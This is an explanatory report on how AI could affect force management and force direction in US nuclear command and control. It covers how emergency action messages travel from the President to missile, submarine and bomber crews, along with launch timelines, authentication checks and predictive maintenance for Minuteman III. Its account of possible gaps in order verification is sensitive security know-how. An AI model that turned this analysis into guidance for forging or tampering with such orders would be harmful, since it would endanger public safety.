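# How AI could affect force management and force direction in nuclear command, control and communications

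## What are force management and force direction?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, facilities and links through which a national leader controls nuclear forces. In the United States, it connects the President to land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers, and it must keep doing so during and after a nuclear attack. US military doctrine divides the work of NC3 into five functions, including force management, which keeps weapons, crews and equipment ready, and force direction, which carries out decisions to use nuclear weapons, to stop using them, or to destroy or disable them.

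Nobody designed the American system as a whole. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components, including warning satellites, radars, ground and airborne command posts, landlines, radios, and receiving terminals aboard bombers and submarines. They trace the system's beginnings to an Arctic radar line of the 1950s and date the last significant upgrade of equipment and facilities to the 1980s.

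### The always/never requirement

NC3 must ensure that crews can always carry out a launch order from the President, whatever the conditions. It must also ensure that no weapon ever launches or detonates without such an order, whether by accident or through misuse. Specialists call this the always/never requirement. The "always" half is known as positive control and the "never" half as negative control.

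Most measures that serve one of the two halves weaken the other. A coded lock on a weapon stops a thief or a rogue crew from arming it, but it could also cause a properly ordered strike to fail, since the code might not arrive. Extra radio channels make an order more likely to reach a submarine after an attack has destroyed some of the transmitters, but each one also gives a forger another place to try to insert an order.

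Requiring more checks on incoming orders stops more forgeries but also blocks more genuine orders. As an invented example, suppose a check wrongly rejects 1% of genuine orders and wrongly accepts 1% of forged ones. If three independent checks must all accept an order, only one forgery in a million gets through, but the share of genuine orders that get through falls from 99% to 97%. Most of the gain against forgeries disappears if a single fault can make all three checks accept a forgery.

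Engineers also treat the two halves differently. The Pentagon's handbook *Nuclear Matters 2016* (2016) distinguishes a weapon's reliability, the probability that it performs as designed, from its safety, which concerns how it fails. People consider an airliner safe as long as its engines and landing gear work and a pilot is there to step in, but a nuclear weapon has to stay safe in a crash even if nobody does anything. A new component that works better on average may therefore help with "always" but not with "never", which depends on what the component does when it breaks.

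### The five functions

The same handbook contains definitions of all five functions. The table condenses them and adds a typical task for each.

| Function | What it covers | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on friendly forces, hostile forces and world events | Checking a satellite's infrared detection of a missile launch against radar |
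| Planning | Developing and changing plans for nuclear use | Choosing an aim point where one weapon would damage several targets |
| Decision-making | Review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons | Bringing the President, the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders into a secure conference |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying forces and weapons | Replacing an ageing component in a warhead |
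| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute, terminate, destroy or disable nuclear weapons | Relaying a presidential order from an E-6B command aircraft to a submarine at sea |

Not all official lists divide the functions in the same way. The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, also has five functions, but its fourth is "receiving and executing Presidential orders" and its fifth is "enabling the management and direction of forces". The fifth combines force management and force direction, while the fourth separates out the part of force direction that matters most in a war. The Department of War's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)*, the current web page of the Pentagon's NC3 office, uses the single phrase "force direction and management".

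Definitions of each function vary too. *JP 3-72* (2020), the armed forces' joint doctrine on nuclear operations, also includes the "generation" of weapons in force direction, which means getting them ready for use. The glossary of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014) breaks force direction into steps: preparing a decision for transmission, sending it, receiving it, authenticating it and coordinating the units that act on it. It limits force management to the assignment and allocation of forces and doesn't mention maintenance. A claim that AI is used in "force management" could therefore refer to a tool that predicts which parts will break or one that decides which unit goes where.

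The abbreviations NC2 and NC3 are also used loosely. NC2, nuclear command and control, is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations through the chain of command. NC3 is the means by which that authority takes effect. The Pentagon listed the five functions under NC2 in 2016 but under NC3 in the handbook's 2020 edition, in the chapter published as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. The difference still matters for AI, because a promise that only a human will decide on nuclear use applies to NC2 and does not settle what software may run in the maintenance databases, radios and message terminals of NC3. A fault there could keep the human's decision from taking effect or change it on the way.

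### How the two functions differ, and where they meet

Force management continues before, during and after a crisis. It consists of many small decisions, such as which crew to certify, which part to replace and which bomber to take out of service for repair. In the most important case, force direction consists of a single order, which may have to be given quickly. A land-based missile can travel between continents in under thirty minutes, and a leader who wanted to launch before incoming warheads landed might have only a few minutes to decide.

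The armed forces also have far more experience with force management than with force direction. Maintenance crews produce records every day. But no US president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, so what the armed forces know about carrying out such an order comes from tests and exercises. The Air Force instruction names one standing programme, Polo Hat, which assesses the NC3 system's readiness and looks for weak points in equipment and procedures.

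Mistakes in force direction are usually harder to reverse than mistakes in force management. A depot that ships the wrong spare part will usually find out at the next inspection and can send the right one. If a missile is launched on a wrong order, it can't be called back. *JP 3-72* notes that bombers can be recalled, but land-based and submarine-launched missiles cannot. Some force management errors are also hard to correct in time. For example, a hidden fault in a radio receiver may do no harm for ten years and then make the receiver miss the one message it was there to pick up.

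Receivers show the connection between force management and force direction most clearly, because an order reaches only the crews whose equipment works. The Pentagon is buying new very-low-frequency receivers for bombers, tankers, command aircraft and missile launch control centres. They are designed to receive emergency action messages, the short coded messages that contain the orders, despite interference from nuclear explosions. Buying, installing and repairing the receivers is force management, while reading a message from one is force direction.

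Messages for both functions also run through shared systems. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations*, the nuclear command and control system includes the means to send emergency action messages, retarget weapons, manage forces and receive reports back from them. An order can tell bomber units to load weapons and go on alert without telling them to fire, which changes the readiness of the force and sets maintenance crews to work. The forces then report back, and leaders use those reports to judge what they could still order.

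Planners put a number on part of this dependence. The Department of Defense calculates the probability that a weapon arrives and detonates in its target area as

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

WSR is the reliability of the warhead and its delivery system in tests, PLS is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP is the chance that it gets through enemy defences. With invented values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is about 0.65. Force management affects this result through WSR. If poor maintenance lowers WSR to 0.8, the result drops to 0.58. No factor covers the chance that the crew receives the order. If that chance is 0.9, the original 0.65 also falls to 0.58, so in this example an unreliable message link lowers the result about as much as poor maintenance does.

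### Kinds of software

Computers have been part of air defence and warning since the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network linked the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Definitions of AI vary. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a second primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, apply the term to everything from fixed rules to software agents. For NC3, it is more useful to ask how far people can predict what a program will do than whether it counts as AI.

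With fixed rules, a programmer writes every condition by hand, such as rejecting a message if its code does not match. Mishra and Reiner put missile early warning in this category. Software with fixed rules identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, and human operators then validate the result. Expert systems extend this approach by storing facts and rules taken from specialists, which a second program, the inference engine, applies to each case.

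In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to past examples instead of using one written by hand. The rule may be a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, such as satellite images with and without a mobile missile launcher, or a predictor, which estimates a quantity, such as the chance that a pump will fail in its next hundred hours of running. The rule exists only as a large set of numerical weights, which an engineer cannot read like a line of code.

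A language model is a large machine-learning system trained on text. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the surrounding program usually picks one partly at random, adds it and repeats. Such a model could summarise a year of repair logs. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as querying a database or ordering a part, reads the result and chooses again until the task is complete. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that with advanced AI, enforcing prohibitions on agents will be far harder than assigning them tasks. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI.

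Nuclear planners have traditionally preferred deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs, pathfinding algorithms and expert systems as deterministic. But they also write that expert systems improve with experience, and a system that keeps learning may later answer the same question differently. A trained classifier is normally deterministic once its developers freeze the weights, so it gives the same image the same score each time. A language model is nearly deterministic if the program always picks the most likely next fragment of text, although small rounding differences between runs can still change the output. Agents seldom produce the same output twice, because the databases and messages they work from keep changing.

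Determinism also provides only limited assurance, because a deterministic classifier that mistakes one kind of glare for a rocket plume will make that mistake every time. If fixed rules are few and simple, an engineer can work out beforehand which inputs will trigger them. With a learned component, the engineer has to rely on testing, which can cover only a small share of the inputs that might occur.

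### What the public record shows about AI in US NC3

Officials have said openly that they want AI but have disclosed little about where they use it. General Anthony Cotton was head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, when he submitted a 2025 statement to Congress that Mishra and Reiner reproduce. He wrote that the command would use AI and machine learning (ML) to speed up human decision-making, with a human "in the loop". He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", so most of the adoption presumably still lay ahead.

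Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued the same approach. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Correll told the command's Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon is integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernises NC3. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports him saying that the first country to harness AI fully and responsibly would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage" in uses including logistics, a large part of force management, and command and control. These remarks describe general aims, however, and do not identify an AI system in use for either force management or force direction.

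Mishra and Reiner go further and describe AI as already present in NC3 in narrow supporting roles, including monitoring, predictive maintenance and operator training. Their most concrete case is Pathfinder, a situation monitoring tool at the North American Aerospace Defense Command that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Predictive maintenance is the use closest to force management, but they name no nuclear system that uses it, and the research they cite beside it is Army work on algorithms for coalition operations. They also say that expert systems inside nuclear command have made decisions faster, but they do not name one. Their account makes it plausible that learned components help to maintain nuclear forces, but it documents no case of this and gives no example of a learned component that handles a nuclear order.

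Secrecy limits what anyone can infer from such gaps. Even the technical performance criteria for the nuclear command and control system are secret, as the reference list of the 2014 Air Force instruction shows.

Two well-informed accounts appear to contradict each other. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. A year later Isabelle Williams wrote in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, published her article and described the integration as "underway" in its summary.

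Most of the conflict comes from the word "integration". Williams uses it to cover intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, decision support and the wider information environment. Shanahan describes much the same uses as indirect integration into systems next to NC3, which he calls "all but certain". Their worries differ slightly. Shanahan fears that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events, while Williams fears that they may come to depend on AI-generated assessments to keep up. A disagreement about what counts as AI adds to the confusion. If rule-based warning software counts, as it does for Mishra and Reiner, then AI has been inside NC3 for decades, and Shanahan's sentence can be right only if he means newer systems that learn from data.

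Some of the difference is real. Shanahan's claim was about intentions, and Cotton's remarks earlier that year about adopting machine learning in the "nuclear systems architecture" look like evidence of such an intention. Decision support is also hard to separate from direct integration, because the Pentagon's definition of the decision-making function includes decision-support tools. If Williams means tools that nuclear commanders use in that function, she is describing direct integration, and Shanahan's statement no longer holds. She names no such tool in her article, so readers cannot tell whether she means this.

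## How does a strike order reach the crews?

Only the President can authorise US nuclear use. Officers at the Pentagon convert the President's spoken choice into an emergency action message and send it by landline, radio and satellite to the crews, who then turn launch keys or drop bombs. Official documents outline this chain, but most of the timings, and most of what the public knows about procedures inside a launch centre, come from former officers and researchers who have interviewed them.

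### From the President's choice to a message

The system's designers mainly had a surprise attack in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service briefing paper *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the President would join an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These advisers would assess the attack and explain the options. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) distinguishes this conference from the formal nuclear decision conference. The officer in charge of the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, opens the decision conference once the President wants to discuss a nuclear strike. A President could also call the war room with no attack under way. The steps would be much the same, but the officers would have time to ask questions.

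A military aide who stays near the President carries a satchel, the "football", with a book of prepared strike options. The President can pick one of these or ask STRATCOM for a new one. Planners can prepare a new option for a few weapons fairly quickly, but a crisis would not leave time to prepare one for hundreds, partly because lawyers have to review it.

Accounts conflict on whether the football holds secure communications equipment. Knight-Boyle writes that it does, but according to a photo caption in Bruce Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), it does not. If the caption is right, a travelling President depends on whatever secure phones the car or aircraft carries. Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer who later campaigned to change the launch procedure, considers those links far less reliable than the ones at the White House.

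The war room then issues a challenge, and the President must prove their identity by answering with a code from a plastic card called the "biscuit". A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day. These codes cannot launch or unlock anything, although people often call them "the nuclear codes".

Nobody besides the President has to approve the order. General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman would help authenticate the President's order but was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. According to Blair, the Secretary of Defense does not confirm the order.

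War-room staff listen to the conference and start preparing the order while the President is still deciding. Once the identity code matches, they put the order into a fixed format and encrypt it. According to Knight-Boyle, the order is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.

Accounts differ on who sends the order to the crews. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the President transmits it to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, and STRATCOM then implements it. Blair says the war room sends it directly to the crews and to STRATCOM at the same time. If Blair is right, senior commanders outside the war room have no chance to catch a mistake in the message before the crews start acting on it.

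### Why the order goes out on many paths

The war room sends the same message over several channels at once, because an attacker would try to destroy or jam them and no single channel works in all conditions. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, explains that signals in some frequency bands are easier to jam or imitate, while others fail in the electrical disturbance after a nuclear explosion. The Department of Defense expects some systems to keep working through nuclear effects and others to stop working for minutes or hours.

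To illustrate with invented numbers, if four independent channels each have a 70% chance of delivering an order, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. Extra channels help less if they share a weak point. If there is also a 5% chance that a fault in shared encryption software disables all four, the figure drops to about 94%, and adding more channels with the same software barely raises it.

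Submarines are the hardest to reach. Seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves, and it absorbs high frequencies much faster than low ones. Physicists measure this by the skin depth δ, the distance over which a wave's strength falls to 37% of its starting value. In seawater it is roughly

δ ≈ 250 / √f metres

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 300 MHz, a frequency that some military satellites use, the skin depth is about 1.4 centimetres, so even a thin layer of water blocks the signal. At 20 kHz, in the very low frequency (VLF) band, it is about 1.8 metres. Ten metres down, roughly 0.4% of the signal's strength remains, and a sensitive receiver can still pick up a powerful transmitter. A submarine can also use satellites, but only by raising an antenna above the surface, which could give away its position.

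VLF radio needs an enormous transmitting antenna because its waves are so long (15 kilometres at 20 kHz). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the E-6B aircraft solves this by trailing a long wire behind it in flight. VLF also carries data very slowly, because the whole band is narrower than the spectrum one FM radio station occupies.

### Why the message is short and coded

The message is short mainly because the channels are slow. At an illustrative rate of 50 bits per second and 8 bits per character, an order of 150 characters takes 24 seconds to send. A page of 3,000 characters would take eight minutes, and the President might have less time than that to decide.

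Short messages are also more likely to arrive intact. If noise corrupted one character in a thousand, a 150-character order would arrive without an error 86% of the time, and a 3,000-character page 5% of the time. Error-correcting codes and repeat broadcasts improve both figures but use more of the channel's capacity.

The message can be this short because the crews already hold the plans. The war room only has to identify the plan, and the crew's equipment supplies the targets. Encryption keeps the contents from an eavesdropper, and the fixed format leaves the crew little to interpret. But one wrong digit in a plan number may produce the number of another valid plan, and the crew can't spot the error from context, as a reader of plain English often could. Designers can guard against this with check digits, which are extra characters calculated from the rest of the message.

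An emergency action message may order a crew to prepare for a launch rather than carry one out, so the crew has to know which kind of order it is reading. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls being on alert in an underground launch centre in Montana during the Cold War when a message came from the Pentagon around midnight, ordering his two-man crew to get ready to fire dozens of Minuteman missiles.

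### The links and their planned replacements

The Pentagon is replacing much of the equipment that carries these messages. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 to 2034, a figure that also covers missile warning. The table combines the primer's account with those of Hays and of Cortino and Murphy.

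| Link | Part in the order chain | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon war room, the Raven Rock bunker in Pennsylvania and STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska | Draft and send orders | Upgraded secure phones, satellite terminals and cyber defences |
| E-4B aircraft | Flying command centre for the President and Secretary of Defense | E-4C, in the mid to late 2030s |
| E-6B aircraft | Relays orders to all three kinds of force and can launch Minuteman missiles itself | E-130J for the relay to submarines; "Looking Glass-Next" programme for other missions |
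| VLF stations on shore | Broadcast to submerged submarines | Newer naval broadcast and radio-room systems |
| Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Carry jam-resistant messages worldwide | Evolved Strategic Satcom, by the 2030s |

Old and new equipment will overlap for years. Cortino and Murphy expect the E-130J to replace the E-6B in the late 2020s, but the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to fiscal year 2038, according to the Congressional Research Service. The E-130J will take over only the job of relaying orders to submarines, so the Air Force has to find another way to fill the E-6B's roles as a command post and airborne launch centre. During the overlap, an order may pass through both Cold War analogue equipment and new digital networks. Hays considers the connections between old and new systems especially vulnerable to cyberattack.

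### What the crews do

A missile crew is two officers in an underground launch centre. When the order arrives, they open a locked safe, take out a sealed authenticator and compare its code with the one in the message. If the codes match, they enter the plan number into the launch computer, which sets the missiles' targets, and use the unlock codes from the message. At the set time, both officers turn their keys together.

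Under the two-person rule, no one may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer together open a safe that holds the fire-control key, and a launch reportedly takes four people.

Five crews in missile launch centres share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. When a crew turns its keys, that counts as a vote to launch, and Knight-Boyle reports that two votes are enough. The rule is a compromise between making sure that missiles always launch when ordered and making sure that they never launch without authorisation. One disloyal crew cannot launch anything, and three crews that refuse an order cannot stop the other two from carrying it out. If each crew had an independent 80% chance of receiving the order, the squadron would launch over 99% of the time with two votes required, but only 33% of the time if all five were.

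The unlock code opens the coded lock on the weapon, which is a permissive action link or a similar device. Blair writes that only the war room and its alternates, such as STRATCOM, hold the codes that go into a launch order. Two officers who decided to start a war on their own would therefore lack the unlock code. But the lock opens for anyone who has the code, so it cannot establish that the President gave the order.

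### Three checks that people often confuse

The war room uses the identity check to confirm that the person giving the order is the President. The crews take no part in this check. They never see the biscuit's code and would have no way to test it.

Authentication is meant to establish that the message is genuine. If the codes match, the crews assume that the order came from the President, but a match shows only that the sender had access to a command centre's codes. Unless the designers also link the code to the rest of the message, for example with a cryptographic checksum over the whole text, someone could change the plan number and the code would still match. Public accounts mention both a matching code and encryption but do not explain how the two work together.

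The third requirement is that the crew understands the order. A crew can misread a genuine message, which is one reason for having two officers and a fixed format. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, mentions an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He gives no date and does not say how far the message got. If his account is accurate, a headquarters that holds real codes made a mistake about whether an order was real.

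Submarines may have one more safeguard. Blair writes that if an order arrived without an earlier rise in alert level, the boats would surface to confirm that it was valid. This would help guard against a forged order, but it would take time and expose the boats.

None of these checks covers the step in which the war room turns the President's words into a message. Suppose the President chooses option 4 and an officer enters option 14. The President's identity is confirmed, the codes match and the crews correctly read the order as option 14. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) requires that improvements to the system ensure that "no action other than presidential-intended action will be taken". Meeting that requirement also means comparing the war room's message with the President's choice, and the public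 accounts do not describe such a check.

### How little time there is for transmission

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the US coast might take half that. Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, in which the President decides to launch before the warheads land, is an expert's reconstruction. The Pentagon has published nothing comparable.

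| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | US satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that it is an attack |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the President and call advisers into the conference |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the President |
| 10–17 | Radars confirm the attack while the President deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The President chooses an option and proves their identity |
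| 18–20 | The war room formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate it, set targets and unlock missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles launch |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to launch |

The war room has two minutes of the half hour, and the crews have another two. Knight-Boyle thinks the war room could finish in one. The President gets roughly seven minutes to deliberate, which fits the Congressional Research Service's report that some analysts put the decision time at under ten minutes.

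The last missiles leave their silos just as the first warheads arrive, at minute 27. If all 400 Minuteman missiles launched evenly over the five minutes, a one-minute delay in transmitting the order would leave about 80 of them on the ground when the warheads arrive. Designers therefore have good reason to resist any extra check on the order, even one that takes only thirty seconds.

This timetable is almost impossible to meet if nearby submarines attack with 15 minutes' warning. By Blair's figures, the first warning assessment, the identity check, the transmission, the crews' work and the launches take 13.5 minutes in total. That leaves 1.5 minutes to notify and brief the President and for the President to decide.

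The President does not have to launch on warning and could wait until after the attack, because submarines at sea would survive and bombers could leave their bases early. Sending the order would then be less urgent but harder, because the network would have just lost command centres and transmitters. The links best suited to a fast launch may no longer work by then.

### Recall and termination

Force direction also includes stopping a strike. A termination order takes the same route as a launch order, and crews must authenticate it too, because an enemy would gain from forging one. The time available to stop a strike depends on the weapon.

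Once a launch order for land-based missiles has gone out, there is almost no time to cancel it. If the President changed their mind at minute 20, as soon as the order had gone out, the war room might need two minutes for the new message and the crews two more to authenticate it. The crews could then act on it at minute 24. By then about 160 of the 400 missiles would have launched, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight. Blair thinks a later attempt by STRATCOM to cancel an order would almost certainly fail.

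Submarines take longer to fire. Lewis puts the launch process at twelve minutes in *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, and Blair and Knight-Boyle put it at about fifteen. A termination order could arrive in that time if the crew is still monitoring communications. After that process, a submarine launches one missile every 15 seconds, so it would need about five minutes to fire 20.

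Bombers leave far more time because they need eight hours or more to reach their targets and commanders can recall them on the way. But in a war like the one in Blair's timeline, a recall would have to get through hours after warheads had struck the United States, when the bombers may be hard to reach.

Leaders also need to know which strikes can still be stopped. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore require end-to-end assessments of both the network that carries orders to the forces and the network that returns their reports.

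### Where software acts, and where a learned component could go

Software already acts at many points in the chain. The Joint Staff must certify new systems that distribute emergency action messages, and old ones that undergo major changes, before use, so any machine-learning component in those systems would need to pass certification too. In the list below, only the satellite entry is based on a published description of a real programme. The other machine-learning components are technical possibilities.

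- In the conference, automated displays present warning data, which officers confirm by voice with the sensor sites. A learned component could classify the sensor data or summarise the discussion.
- Planners use software to keep strike options current. A model could propose a new option when none of the prepared ones fits.
- A code machine generates the biscuit's codes. Software that recognises voices could add a second identity check, though good voice imitations would weaken it.
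- The war room formats and encrypts the order, presumably with software. A speech-recognition model could fill in the plan number from the President's words, or compare the finished draft with a recording and flag a mismatch.
- Satellites, aircraft and ground terminals relay the message. Hays describes Evolved Strategic Satcom as a design that leaves room for machine learning, which could manage the links or detect faults.
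- Receivers turn radio signals back into characters. A learned filter could recover a weak VLF signal from noise, but it could also produce a plausible character that nobody sent.
- Crews compare authentication codes and enter unlock codes. Both steps require an exact match, which fixed rules handle perfectly well, so a learned component would add a way to fail and no obvious benefit.
- Launch computers turn a plan number into targets. This is also a fixed lookup, unless planners want to change targets during the war.
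- Forces report back on what they have received and done. A language model could condense hundreds of reports for commanders, who might then decide whether to send a termination order on the strength of its summary.

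## What could machine learning do for force management, and how could it fail?

Force management produces plenty of records for machine learning to use, and many people regard it as the low-risk place to try AI in the nuclear forces. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests gaining experience with low-stakes uses first, such as predictive maintenance, where he thinks errors might cause only "minor inconveniences".

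McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) are less confident. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, their study at the research organisation CNA for the State Department, lists the operation and maintenance of nuclear forces among the areas where AI could either raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on how a country uses it. Force management covers everything from ordering a pump to deciding who may stand next to a warhead, so the consequences of a mistake vary greatly from one task to another.

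### Maintenance and spare parts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Military Readiness* (2022) distinguishes three ways of maintaining weapons. In reactive maintenance, technicians fix a part after it breaks, and in preventive maintenance, they replace it at fixed intervals. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past records to estimate when the part will fail, so that technicians can replace it shortly before.

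Maintenance at Minuteman III missile sites mostly follows a fixed schedule, with a major overhaul every eight years. Hill Air Force Base's *Programmed Depot Maintenance* describes a newer "predictive health measure", which scores the condition of each silo and launch control centre relative to its place in that cycle. The missile wings use the scores to decide where to send limited resources. A machine-learning model could go further by using electrical readings, temperatures and repair history to estimate how likely a particular part is to fail in the coming weeks.

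The armed services have reported large benefits from predictive maintenance on other equipment. The table gives some of the results they described to GAO.

| Equipment | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | $215 million in avoided costs over six years |
| Army AH-64 Apache helicopters | 12% lower parts costs, and one gearbox fault caught perhaps hours before failure |
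| Marine Corps amphibious assault vehicles | 32% less downtime and 6% higher availability after 18 months |
| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | An estimated 29 emergency landings avoided |
| Navy F/A-18 jets and related aircraft | About 80% fewer incidents in which low oxygen or pressure changes impaired the crew |
| Ten Air Force B-1 bombers | An estimated $5 million saved in two years |

These figures are the services' own estimates from limited experience, and most of the services had no dedicated measures for judging predictive maintenance. The DoD Inspector General (2022) set out to audit whether predictive maintenance had met its cost and availability goals, but had to change the audit's aim because the services had not fully implemented it twenty years after the Pentagon first told them to start. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations. The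 Air Force had chosen a lead office and updated its plan, but GAO was still waiting for the Air Force's metrics and procedures for monitoring results.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from conventional weapons. GAO's review covered vehicles, ships and aircraft, and the B-1 no longer carries nuclear weapons. The Navy's rules for ships and submarines allow exclusions for ballistic missile systems. Predictive maintenance does not always involve AI, so some of the reported savings may come from better sensors and simple statistics.

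The clearest sign that the nuclear forces are interested in AI came in July 2026, when the Air Force asked companies about building an AI agent for the Minuteman III programme. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026), the programme keeps its data in about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives, and staff spend many hours combining the data to work out when parts may need replacing. The agent would bring design drawings, maintenance records and other data together in one interface. Earlier attempts to join up the data failed. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* gives AI no role in launching missiles. It is only market research and does not commit the Air Force to buying anything.

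Work on spare parts has gone further. ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support* describes a $31 million contract, running to June 2029, for software to find gaps in the supply of missile parts. Companies have promised more than this for years. BigDATAwire (2022) reported on Virtualitics, an AI company whose models were supposed to recommend repairs for aircraft and intercontinental missiles, taking into account parts supply and technicians' schedules.

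Predicting that a part will fail helps only if a replacement is available. In Air University's *Overcoming the Nuclear Enterprise Sustainment Crisis*, the three missile wings write that many components no longer have a supplier. The wing at Minot adds, in Air University's *Nuclear Sustainment*, that its field units spent more than two years below their minimum levels of essential equipment and that the supply system has no motor generators. A model that correctly predicted the failure of a motor generator would only give the wing more time to look for a substitute. In 2022, GAO found that the Air Force office that promotes predictive maintenance had no authority to increase stocks of spare parts to support that work.

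McDonnell and colleagues suggest that AI could also find a tampered microchip or a wrongly calibrated fuse earlier than existing supply-chain checks do. Earlier detection would help with both halves of the always/never requirement, since a bad part can stop a weapon from working or weaken a safety device.

### False alarms in a force of 400 missiles

The United States keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles deployed, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025). Suppose that 1% of them have a fault that will disable them this week, and that a model catches 90% of these faults but wrongly flags 5% of the sound missiles.

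| | Fault due this week | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.6 | 19.8 | 23.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.4 | 376.2 | 376.6 |
| Total | 4 | 396 | 400 |

Only 3.6 of the 23.4 flags, or about 15%, point to faulty missiles. Sound missiles outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces most of the flags.

A false flag reduces alert time if technicians have to take the missile off alert to check it. If each check takes a day, the false flags take up 19.8 missile-days a week, equivalent to keeping almost three missiles permanently out of service. The correct flags save some time, because a planned repair is usually quicker than an unplanned one. If a planned repair takes one day and an unplanned one takes three, the model saves 7.2 missile-days a week but loses 19.8, so the force has fewer missiles on alert than it would without the model. The model would break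 even if an unplanned failure kept a missile out of service for six and a half days.

Checks also put the missile and the maintenance team at risk. The team has to drive to an uncrewed site, open a silo that normally protects the missile, and handle live equipment under guard. In 2014 a Minuteman III stopped working during a diagnostic test, and the team looking for the cause then had an accident. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Mishap Withheld* puts the damage at $1.8 million. That missile had a real problem, but a false flag would make a team take similar risks for nothing. If one visit in a thousand damaged a missile, the roughly 1,030 false flags each year would lead to about one damaged missile.

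Technicians would also waste spare parts if they replaced one at every flag, using 6.5 parts for each fault they prevented. The Air Force is already so short of some parts that in 2020 the Secretary of Defense allowed it to conduct fewer test flights and save parts for later ones. Those flights are a critical source of data on the missiles' reliability, so wasting parts could eventually leave the Air Force with less of that data.

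The Air Force could avoid much of this by running a remote test after each flag, before anyone opens a silo. If the test had the same error rates as the model, and its errors were independent of the model's, about 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the model and test together would miss 0.76 faults a week, compared with 0.4 for the model alone.

Commercial users seem to do far better than 15%. GAO mentions an airline that claims more than 95% of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. To match that figure in the missile example, the model could wrongly flag only about one sound missile in 2,000, a hundredth of the assumed false-alarm rate. But airliners fly every day and wear out many identical parts, so an airline's model has many failures to learn from. Missiles sit in silos for years, and the most important parts of a nuclear weapon rarely fail. Rare faults are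 the hardest to predict without many false alarms.

Missed faults matter most if they share a cause. Minuteman III entered service in 1970 with a planned life of ten years, and the Air Force is considering keeping it until 2050. Officials told GAO that diodes, resistors and capacitors in the ground equipment could degrade to unacceptable levels. Past records can't show how parts will behave at ages they have never reached, so a model trained on those records might miss the same ageing fault in every silo.

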